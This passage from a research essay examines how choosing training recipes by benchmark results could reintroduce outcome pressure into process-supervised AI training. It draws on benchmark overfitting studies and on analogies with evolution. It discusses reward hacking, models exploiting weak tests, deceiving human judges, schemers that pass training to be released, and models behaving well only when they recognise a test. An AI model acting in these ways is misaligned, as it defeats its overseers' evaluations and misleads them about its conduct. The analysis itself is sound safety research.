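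The developer of such a system can't tell from the reward when to stop training. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) stopped each run at its highest accuracy on validation problems and reported that checkpoint. One of their rewards depended only on how short the answer was. It raised the overall accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on six maths benchmarks from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training on correct answers.

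A reward for short answers contains no mathematics, so the training must have brought out abilities the model already had. The researchers used correct answers to choose which checkpoint to keep, though not to compute the reward. It is unclear how much this choice contributed to the 22-point gain, most of which may have come from the training. But every run that improved would have collapsed if it had continued long enough, so a developer without correct answers would have needed another way to decide when to stop before that happened.

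He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for the full 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. With a small enough dataset, a developer may therefore not need correct answers to choose a checkpoint.

In these experiments, choosing checkpoints by whether their answers are correct protects against reward hacking, because it rejects those that have learned to raise the reward without solving problems. Checking final answers could protect process-supervised training in the same way, as long as the model can't fake those answers too.

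Developers can also withhold correct answers from the overseer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a process reward model (PRM) from a language model's own judgements of which step contains the first error, without human step labels or known answers. The paper tests this PRM partly by best-of-8 selection, where it is competitive with several PRMs trained on human labels. If a developer used this test to choose among versions, the choice would depend on correct answers.

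### What carries over to process supervision

A model's performance can depend heavily on a signal that it never sees in training. If a process-supervised model does as well as an outcome-trained one, this does not prove that judging steps was enough, because final results may have been used to choose the overseer's prompt, the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision about a method, and they warn against using hyperparameters that someone else tuned on the same benchmark. A team that copies a published recipe for process supervision may therefore depend on final answers that it has never looked at.

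Developers could measure this dependence by repeating the choice without results. They would choose one recipe by its final answers and another, from the same pool, by how highly people rate its steps on new problems. The difference in final-answer error between the two recipes would show how much the results had contributed. If the overseer rated the steps, the comparison could fail as choosing by weak labels did. An overseer that accepts the sentence about two days in a day during training will also accept it during validation, so the developers would need a more reliable judge.

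The weak supervision results also suggest that using labels to choose a model is less efficient than training on them. This fits the bit counts for recipe selection and outcome training, although classifying text is very different from training an agent.

These studies measure performance and don't test for unwanted strategies. In few-shot learning and weak supervision, the withheld labels are correct answers, so a model that agrees with them more often is better at the task. The researchers object that the methods need more labels than their developers admit. The worry about process supervision is that a model may get good results by deceiving people or exploiting a flawed measure. A model that sorts film reviews has no opportunity to do either. ADAPET's 3.3 points are therefore evidence that a small choice can improve results, but not that it makes a model more likely to cheat.

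Offline reinforcement learning is a closer match, because its policies act over many steps and could in principle exploit a flaw in the reward. But the comparisons report only the total reward, so a policy that exploited a flaw would look like a good one. Distractor policies get chosen through luck in a few trials, not because they game the score. To test whether choosing recipes by score favours gaming, researchers would need a task with both a flawed score and a corrected one, such as Camera Dropbox. They could train many MONA agents under different recipes, choose some by each score, and count how often the chosen agents block the camera.

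## Comparison with benchmark overfitting

Developers who choose models by benchmark results usually worry that the model they pick will do worse on new questions. Benchmark overfitting is the gap between a model's score on a reused test and its score on fresh questions of the same kind. Researchers have measured this gap for many benchmarks and often found it small. The gap would also be small if choosing by results had worked exactly as the developers intended, so a small gap doesn't show that the choice has little effect on the models.

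### What a higher score can hide

A higher benchmark score can come from a better model, but it can also come from luck, leaked questions or an exploit. A lucky model happens to do better on the test questions than it would on similar ones. A model that saw leaked questions in training may remember the answers. A model that uses an exploit does achieve the measured result, but in a way its developers would reject.

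As an illustration, suppose four models repair faults in software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests:

| Model | Old benchmark | Fresh problems with similar tests | Repairs that an engineer would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lucky | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on leaked answers | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Exploits weak tests | 70% | 70% | 50% |

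Fresh problems expose the lucky model and the one trained on leaked answers, because both models' scores fall back to 60%. They don't expose the model that exploits weak tests, because it leaves a repair incomplete whenever the tests check only part of the job, even on problems it has never seen.

Farquhar and colleagues note that people sometimes treat overfitting and reward hacking as the same thing. They define overfitting as a failure to generalize to deployment conditions, and attribute reward hacking to a reward that does not match what the designers want. Reward hacking can therefore happen "even when generalization is perfect", as the use of nationality in their loan experiment illustrates.

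### Why repeated testing can mislead

Luck becomes more of a problem as developers run more tests, especially if earlier scores influence later models. Suppose first that a developer prepares k models without looking at the test, then scores them all on n random questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit on the probability that at least one score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε:

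P ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

For a 5% risk, ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)), so the possible error grows roughly as √(ln k / n). On 10,000 questions, the possible error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for 100 and 2.5 for 10,000.

This formula no longer applies if the developer designs each model after seeing how the previous ones scored. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating overfitting, explains that this is why researchers came to suspect the standard image benchmarks, even though their test sets are large enough for models prepared in advance. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows with ln k if the tests are fixed in advance, but can grow in proportion to k if each test depends on earlier results. The error can then be of the order of √(k/n).

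Blum and Hardt demonstrate benchmark overfitting with an attack on a leaderboard, the public ranking in a machine learning competition. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and the attacker, who knows nothing about them, submits 1,000 random answer sheets. The best sheet will score about 52.6% by luck. The attacker then keeps the sheets that got at least half the answers right and, for each question, gives the answer that most of them gave. These sheets do slightly better than chance on this test on average, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The combined sheet should score about 61% on this test, but it would get only 50% on fresh questions.

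An honest analyst can make much the same mistake. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an analyst has 1,000 samples of 500 measurements that are all pure noise. The analyst flips the sign of every measurement whose sample average is negative, then combines them all. The true average of the combination is 0, but in the same samples it will appear to be about √(2 × 500/(π × 1,000)), or 0.56 standard deviations. A developer who settles hundreds of recipe options one by one on the same benchmark is in a similar position, because using earlier scores to guide a search can make the scores less trustworthy.

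One remedy is to give developers less exact feedback. Dwork and colleagues prove that adding independent random noise to each reported score reduces the number of questions needed from roughly k to roughly √k. Blum and Hardt's Ladder instead displays the best score so far and changes it only when a new entry beats it by more than a set step, so participants can't learn from small differences, many of which are due to luck. If the best score is 70% and the step is 1 point, an entry that scores 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, while one that scores 71.4% raises it to a rounded 71%.

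With a suitable step, the Ladder's error for k entries on a test of n questions is at most on the order of the cube root of ln(kn)/n. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 entries on a test of 10,000 questions could cause an error of about 12 points under the Ladder, but could make the scores on an ordinary leaderboard meaningless. Blum and Hardt also tried a version that sets the step with a statistical test. Under their attack, its error was no larger than the best of the random sheets would be expected to gain by luck. On 1,785 real entries to a competition for predicting photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

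Blum and Hardt suggest that many developers already behave as if they were using the Ladder. A team that uses a test only to check whether its latest model is well above its previous best learns little about individual questions. This may explain why reusing a test often does less harm than the theory allows. However, the Ladder only makes scores more accurate. If a benchmark gives full marks for an exploit, accurate scores make it easier to find the recipe that exploits it best.

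### What happened on fresh questions

Dwork and colleagues thought competitions often showed significant overfitting, but larger studies later found less. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, after researchers had used both benchmarks for almost a decade. They took new images from the original sources and copied the original labelling process as closely as they could.

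Every model did worse on the new images, but the ranking hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. A straight line described the CIFAR-10 results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

A model that was 5 points better on the old images was about 8.5 points better on the new ones. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. If later models had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

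Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models on the old test, the distribution gap from differences in the kind of images, and the generalization gap from chance in drawing the new sample. On ImageNet, chance could explain only about 1 point in either direction. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level, so they attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. All three gaps compare scores under the same marking rule, so an exploit that works equally well on old and new images adds nothing to any of them.

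The competition platform Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because it usually divides a test set at random, using the public part for the leaderboard during the competition and the private part for the final ranking. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 entries. Any overfitting was typically small, for example less than 1 point of accuracy, even among the best entries. Where the gaps were larger, the test set was usually very small or the organisers had not divided it at random.

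Automated hyperparameter search is closer to recipe selection. A search overtunes when it ends with settings that do worse on new data than those it would have chosen if stopped earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports some overtuning in about 40% of the searches it analysed.

For language models, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems similar to those in GSM8K. To check that the two sets were equally hard, they had people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. People solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems may have been slightly easier.

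Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had memorized some of them. A model could memorize questions and still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

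| Benchmark | Fresh test | Drop in accuracy | Ranking on the fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 new images | 3 to 15 points | Almost unchanged |
| ImageNet | 10,000 new images | 11 to 14 points | Almost unchanged |
| 120 Kaggle competitions | Private part of each test set | Typically under 1 point in accuracy competitions | Outside the study, because chance reorders entries with similar scores |
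| GSM8K | 1,205 new problems | Up to 8 points | Less reliable: many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse |

### Leaked questions and rankings

GSM1k shows why results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models, whose training data is often unknown. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) examines why benchmarks led to progress even though researchers shared their test sets freely. In an essay with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet only in size, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

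Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. A worse model may rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that they are equally prepared. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem because adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

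*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more reassuring. It separates leaks that raise all models' scores by similar amounts from leaks that help some models more than others. Most of the effect was common to all 47 public models in the study, so their scores were too high but their ranking rarely changed.

When one developer compares recipes, test questions that have leaked into data shared by all the recipes will probably have little influence on the choice. But if the developer is comparing data mixes, a mix that happens to contain test questions has an advantage, and choosing by score will tend to keep it.

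Testing a model on fresh questions doesn't always reveal that test questions leaked into its training data. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found reworded versions of 76% of the CodeForces test set and all of MBPP, another programming benchmark, in the data from Olmo 3's later training stages. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points when the reworded questions were about as common as in real training data. Results on similar benchmarks mostly did not improve. A model can therefore have a small overfitting gap and still have learned only a narrow skill.

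Developers can also aim for a particular benchmark without any leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing". It probably includes generating practice problems modelled on a benchmark's training questions, as Olmo 3's developers did for MATH. For leaks, the paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked question marked wrong. It cites audits in which an agent stated hidden test requirements that nobody had given it in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never stated any. The agent kept following those requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them. Marking leaked questions wrong would remove credit for remembered answers, but not for exploits that don't rely on them.

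### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified had both leaks and faulty marking. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, which must then pass tests the model has not seen. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers had checked the problems, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

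OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. These faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common fault was a test that checked for details the task did not require, and so rejected correct repairs. Second, all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems.

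These two faults can reinforce each other. In one problem, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 had memorized from the project's release notes that programmers added this parameter at about that time. A better programmer without that information might have failed. A developer who chose between recipes using this benchmark would have selected partly for knowledge of these projects' history rather than programming skill.

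Models can also cheat by looking up solutions they haven't memorised. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, calls *SWE-bench Verified* "flawed" on its page about the benchmark. When Epoch AI runs it, it blocks network access and deletes all project history after the original bug report, because models could otherwise look up the human fix, as in the Django case. A test with new problems would not reveal this, because models could cheat the same way on any new problem whose solution was in the project's history.

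OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The switch roughly tested whether new questions solve the problem, although the new tasks were also longer and more realistic. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. The pass rate of leading models on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

But a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Many tests were again too strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The AI-assisted review found this second fault in 4.1% of all tasks, while human engineers found it in 9.4%. Both benchmarks take their tests from real projects, where programmers often write a test to check one particular change, so new problems from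 similar projects can have the same weaknesses.

For recipe selection, tests that are too weak are more worrying than tests that are too strict. An overly strict test may cause a good recipe to be overlooked, but a weak test gives an advantage to recipes whose models leave repairs unfinished.

### Low overfitting and outcome pressure

If a ranking holds on new questions, the developer has chosen models that really are better at the measured outcome. Low overfitting may therefore be a sign that outcome pressure worked, and is not evidence that the pressure was low. In the earlier example of 100 recipes, about 4 points of the winner's lead were luck and 2.2 were real. A benchmark of 10,000 questions instead of 500 would nearly eliminate overfitting, cutting the luck to about 0.3 points, and would raise the real gain to 3.6.

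Estimating outcome pressure requires comparing the winner with the other candidates on fresh questions. Suppose the average candidate scores 70% on both old and fresh questions. A winner that scores 70.3% on the old questions and 70.1% on the fresh ones has an overfitting gap of 0.2 points, and so does a winner that scores 80.3% and 80.1%. But on fresh questions, the first winner beats the average candidate by only 0.1 points, while the second beats it by 10.1.

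Progress on ImageNet resembles the second case. From AlexNet, an influential early neural network, to the best model Recht and colleagues tested, accuracy rose 26 percentage points on the old images and 28 on the new ones. Most of this gain presumably came from better ideas and more computing, not from selection alone, but researchers kept many of those ideas because they raised the score.

A large gap can mean that selection had little real effect. If the winner's whole lead was luck, the developer has chosen a model that is no better than the others at the task or at exploiting the benchmark. The score is misleading, but the choice has not made the model more dangerous. This does not apply to gaps caused by leaks, because training on leaked questions changes what the model learns.

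The studies of reused tests give little information about exploits, because an exploit can work on a new test as well as the old one. If most photographs of cows in a collection also show grass, a classifier that looks for grass will do well on both the old test and a new one from the same source. GSM1k has a similar limit for reasoning, because its marking program reads only the last number in each answer and would accept the face-mask solution. If a lenient overseer prompt gained an advantage through bad steps, that advantage could easily survive on GSM1k.

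To detect this, developers have to change both the questions and what counts as success. They could measure trace error on new maths problems, or ask engineers whether they would accept a model's repairs. The held-out tests in Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment were this kind of change.

The new measure can itself become a target. If developers repeatedly choose recipes by trace error on the same 200 solutions, luck will again distort the results, and people will need to read new solutions. Even with a new sample each time, the choice will favour models whose mistakes the readers tend to miss.

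## Comparison with evolution

A model can raise its benchmark score without cheating and still pick up new habits or goals. Evolution is the best-known example of selection by results having this effect. Natural selection shaped how animals learn and what they enjoy, although no brain ever received feedback about how many descendants the animal would leave. Recipe selection likewise shapes training schemes using results that the trained model may never see. If the two processes are similar enough, process-supervised models could become as well adapted to getting good benchmark results as hunger is to getting animals the food they need.

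### What the analogy compares

Organisms carry out behaviour that helped their ancestors reproduce, rather than working out what would help them reproduce now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with taste buds in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay whose title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest important foods. People with this liking left more descendants, so it spread. It now leads people to ice cream, even where calories are plentiful and overeating does harm.

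If recipe selection worked like evolution, a process-supervised model would have habits that had raised benchmark scores in the past, such as writing answers that look complete, but it would not aim at high scores. It would keep those habits even where they did harm.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses evolution to introduce a related problem. Training can produce a "mesa-optimizer", a model that itself searches for plans that serve some goal. Evolution produced human brains, which also search for plans, but people plan for food, company and comfort rather than for the frequency of their genes, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger et al. suggest that such substitute goals require less thought. Without pain, for example, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty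 years later.

They call this an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. In their version, natural selection stands for the training algorithm. For recipe selection, the parts line up differently:

| Biology | Hubinger and colleagues' analogy | Analogy with recipe selection |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training algorithm | Developers or AI agents comparing recipes |
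| Reproductive success | Training objective | Measured results |
| Genome | No counterpart | Recipe |
| Learning during a lifetime | No counterpart | Training run |
| Adult brain | Trained model | Trained model |

Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that AI training has no equivalent of the genome. A training algorithm sets each weight directly, whereas natural selection acts on DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly. They call this indirect route an "information funnel" and suspect that it favours compact solutions, including general planning, which can replace many separate rules. They add that a system that learns to design network architectures might have a similar funnel. A recipe is also a funnel, since a short list of settings and prompts helps to determine billions of weights. Strong selection among recipes might therefore favour those that produce planners,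 but this hypothesis depends on another, that funnels favour planning.

### Objections from Byrnes and Pope

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people are unlikely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution built brains. In the analogy he rejects, an automated outer search does most of the design work and finds an inner algorithm that is intelligent without further help from the search. He explicitly excludes hyperparameter search from this analogy, since it adjusts only a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote and understand, but he finds it plausible that such searches will contribute to AGI.

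His main reason is that automated search suits algorithms that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run and rest on a few simple principles. Similarly, engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built something and tested it, rather than breeding one over many generations.

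Byrnes prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code for training and running an agent, and learning during a lifetime corresponds to the training run. This is close to the last column of the table, except that engineers take the place of natural selection. His argument is a good reason not to expect recipe selection to produce strange new minds. It is less reassuring about small changes, because developers can read every word of an overseer's prompt and still not notice that it makes the overseer more lenient. The essay also uses GPT-3 as its example of a recent model, and AI agents that propose and revise whole recipes have since made it less clear that people remain the lead designers.

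Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly jump ahead of the methods that keep AI safe. Pope argues that evolution is evidence about AI only where the same mechanism is at work. In Pope's account, human abilities jumped because culture let people pass on what they learned, most of which had previously been lost at death. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genes. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

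Pope writes that developers do not train AI like this, which is true of the model they release but less true of trial runs. Developers start a small trial model from random weights, update it thousands of times, use its score to help choose a recipe, and then usually don't use the model again. Much less is wasted than in evolution, because developers can keep the data, the records and what they learned.

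Pope also objects to treating modern people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and released into another. In Pope's view, each person learns from birth, so someone who grows up with ice cream is a new training run on new data. This objection makes the comparison with recipe selection more exact, because a developer can also choose a recipe for its results on one kind of data and then use it in a new training run on another. For example, a developer might choose an overseer prompt by its results in maths and then use it to train an agent for office work. The maths results would be little evidence of which office habits the prompt encourages.

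### Variation, inheritance and survival

Applying Pope's rule requires comparing the mechanisms. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants survive and reproduce more than others. A process can meet these conditions without random mutation, and even if it has a designer. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applies them to car designs as well as AI agents. Engineers design every car, but later designs inherit features through patents and blueprints, and reliable or economical designs sell more.

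Recipes clearly vary, though when the same team writes them all, they vary less than one would expect from their number. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) adds that the rate of variation must have a limit. If a developer changes everything at once, the new recipe keeps nothing of what made the old one score well. Teams that test one new data source at a time stay well within this limit.

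Inheritance is more reliable for recipes than for animals, because a developer can copy a file exactly. Models can also inherit habits that earlier models learned, whereas what an animal learns does not enter its genes. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a habit that appeared in one training run can pass to the next generation or to another company's models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, cites Anthropic's statement that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

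As for survival, *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of a textbook on AI safety, observes that people will copy models that seem useful more than models that seem less so, and a model can seem useful without being so. Lenient overseer prompts spread if they raise scores and developers start each new recipe from the last winner, even if nobody wants a lenient overseer. The analogy with evolution holds well in this respect, because selection can favour a trait that nobody chose.

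### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²·S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of the herd. R, the response, is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on:

h² = inherited variance / (inherited variance + other variance)

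Suppose the sheep in a flock grow 4 kg of wool on average, and the farmer breeds from sheep that grow 5 kg. If the heritability, h², is 0.35, their lambs should grow about 4.35 kg. The other 0.65 kg of the parents' lead came from things like good pasture, which the lambs do not inherit.

The shrinkage from measured to real gain in the example of 100 recipes has the same form, since both cases involve predicting a hidden quantity from a noisy measurement of it. Real differences made up 2.25 of the 6.45 units of variance, so h² was 0.35. The winner's measured lead of 6.4 points was S, and its expected real lead of 2.2 points was R.

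The equation also gives different gains for the winning model and the winning recipe. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. If this variation accounts for 1 of the 2.25 units of real variance, differences between recipes account for only 1.25, and h² falls to 0.19. The winning model still leads by 2.2 points, but a new model trained with the same recipe should lead by only about 1.2. A developer who chooses a recipe by testing small models and then trains a large one gets this smaller gain, or less if the recipe works differently at the larger size.

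Breeders make large changes by repeating selection. If each round supplied as much new variation as the first, ten rounds would add about 12 points. Gains can accumulate over generations of models in the same way, although many come from people's new ideas rather than from selection.

Selection also changes traits that nobody measures. The Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives as background, covers any trait z:

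change in average z = Cov(f / average f, z) + average change in z from parent to offspring

Here f is fitness, the rate at which a variant reproduces, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if fitter variants tend to have more of the trait. In the earlier example of a hidden exploit, one benchmark test raised the share of recipes with the exploit from 10% to 25%. With the pass rate as fitness, the covariance is 0.15, which equals this rise. The second term represents the effect of developers revising the survivors. If they notice the exploit and remove it from half of the affected recipes, a deliberate repair that has no counterpart in natural selection, the share falls to 12.5%.

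### Bits gained per generation

Theorists disagree about how much information natural selection can add to a species. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit from Worden's 1995 paper of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per couple. In a stable population, two of the N offspring replace their parents, so the limit measures how selective survival can be. It is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. The geneticist Motoo Kimura had arrived at 1 bit in 1961, treating a generation as the time in which a population doubles. The same reasoning gives log₂ n bits for choosing one recipe from n.

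In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Individuals differ by roughly √G good sites. If the less fit half die, the average rises by a similar amount, and mixing the parents' genes restores the spread for the next generation. A genome of 100 million sites could therefore gain around 10,000 bits per generation, compared with about 1 bit without the mixing.

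Worden rejects the assumption that the benefits of good genes add up. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that grows with population size and with how much fitness varies. The limit can be far above 1 bit in a large population, though real populations need not reach it. They also found that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on many parts of the genome.

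Developers can get a similar benefit from testing many settings together. Olmo 3's developers trained tiny models on random data mixes and fitted a formula to the results, so every run gave them information about every kind of data. Worden's objection applies here too, because the method works less well if the effect of one kind of data depends heavily on the others.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a rough estimate, which it calls naïve, that the human genome contains at least 49 megabytes of information relevant to reproduction, or about 390 million bits. A choice among 100 recipes provides at most 6.6 bits. That is more than Kimura's limit for one generation, but a developer would need about 59 million such choices to reach the genome's total.

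Spending on computing gives a rough idea of how many rounds of recipe selection a company can afford. Pope doubted that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing as its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024, though they did not examine GPT-4. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, over slightly later periods. The rest also paid for generating data, basic research and unreleased models, so it does not measure recipe selection alone. Experiments also tend to use processors less efficiently, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the cost.

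OpenAI spent about $5 billion, including about $500 million on final runs. If the other $4.5 billion had all gone to comparing recipes, it would have paid for 9,000 trials at $500,000 each, which is few by evolution's standards. One blind choice among 9,000 recipes provides 13 bits. If each pair of trials instead settled one yes-or-no question about the recipe, the total would be 4,500 bits. Companies therefore have far too few rounds to build anything as complicated as a brain through selection alone, but enough to change the tendencies of a system that people designed and that gained its knowledge from training.

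### Designed changes instead of random ones

Bit counts don't measure foresight. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and natural selection can't favor a mutation for a benefit that comes later. Developers propose changes that they expect to help, and they can accept a lower score for a while because they expect the design to improve. This foresight lets them find a good recipe in few rounds. An automated agent that works only for a high score could use the same foresight to find an exploit.

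Harris models an extreme case, in which AI programs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. In outline, the population changes like this:

yₜ₊₁ = Q·F·yₜ

The list y records how much of each program exists, F multiplies each amount by the program's fitness, and Q replaces programs with the successors they design. People control F but not Q. Each program designs something new, so no program reappears, and the population need not settle into a stable mix as it can in biology.

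In this model, a program's long-run success depends more on its descendants than on its own fitness. Suppose program A and all its successors have a fitness of 1.2, while program B has a fitness of 1.0 and its successors 1.5. A's line is larger after one generation (1.2 to 1.0), but B's is larger after two (1.5 to 1.44). A developer who keeps only the best current recipe would discard B.

Average fitness can fall indefinitely if each program designs a worse one. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only ever copies itself. Developers do something similar when they keep their best recipe and return to it after a failed experiment. This makes gains in the measured score more dependable, whether they come from skill or from an exploit.

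Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving the people who judge the programs. If usefulness is worth at most 8 points and deception at most 2, the population approaches 10 points, which requires the maximum of both. This assumes that programs can come close to both maximums at once. If deception made a program less useful, selection would produce a compromise between the two.

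Harris suggests that people reward programs for performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of relying on human judgement. This would remove the advantage of fooling human judges, though it would not stop reward hacking. In process supervision, however, the overseer's judgement keeps outcomes out of training. A developer who followed the suggestion when choosing recipes would reduce the pressure to deceive people and increase the pressure to exploit benchmarks. The better choice depends on whether the judge is harder to fool than the benchmark is to exploit.

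The model leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of separate designs. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so a company that has trained five generations of an AI system may still be far from the limit the theorem describes.

### Which motivations selection favours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies selection to "cognitive patterns", computations inside an AI model that influence what the model does. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish it sees. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the pattern. More generally, according to the essay, AI systems should end up with patterns whose behaviour causes their own selection. One can predict which patterns these are by tracing how a pattern's actions could give it influence over the released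 model.

Three kinds of motivation do especially well by this standard. Some models may want reward itself, or something else that leads almost directly to their selection. Schemers are models that want something selection makes possible, such as long-term power, so they try to get through training and be released. Other models may have a mix of narrower motivations that together earn high reward. Models of all three kinds can behave identically during training and very differently afterwards.

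Process supervision stops outcomes from affecting selection, but according to the essay, schemers are just as fit as before. A schemer does whatever leads to its release, which means producing good results under outcome supervision and pleasing the overseer under process supervision. Schemers will not necessarily be common, because their frequency also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning and on which motivations are simplest for a network to represent.

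Developers add a second filter when they test finished models and revise their training. The essay mainly discusses tests for bad motivations. If developers keep revising until their tests find nothing, they may end up with a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The essay suggests that this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the second filter is a benchmark, outcomes again influence which model is released, which process supervision had prevented. Suppose two overseer prompts produce models with different motivations. One model aims to take sound steps, while the other aims to reach the expected answer and has learned to make its steps look sound. Training rewards neither for correct answers. If the second model gets more answers right, the developer keeps it, and its motivation reaches users because of a selection step that doesn't appear in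 the training code. This can happen only if the recipes produce different motivations.

A process-supervised model could come to care about outcomes even without recipe selection. Some goals, such as advancing AI research over several years, are too distant to measure, so developers may have to reward steps that seem to make progress. According to the essay, a model trained this way might come to want the progress itself, because the developers designed their approval to track it closely.

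The essay gives reasons for caution about how much its model of selection can predict. Current AI systems often finish training without hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. The order of events can also matter. If an overseer catches a crude hack early, the AI may never try a subtler version that would have received more reward. In future, large amounts of AI labour might shape motivations so deliberately that a simple account of selection is no longer useful.

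In May 2026 the author added that the model still seemed quite predictive for the short and medium term, but that it left out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main source of AI motivations. The author also expected cultural processes to matter, as they did for people, once AI systems stay coherent long enough to pass ideas on. Both influences could continue after release, when the developer has already chosen the training recipe.

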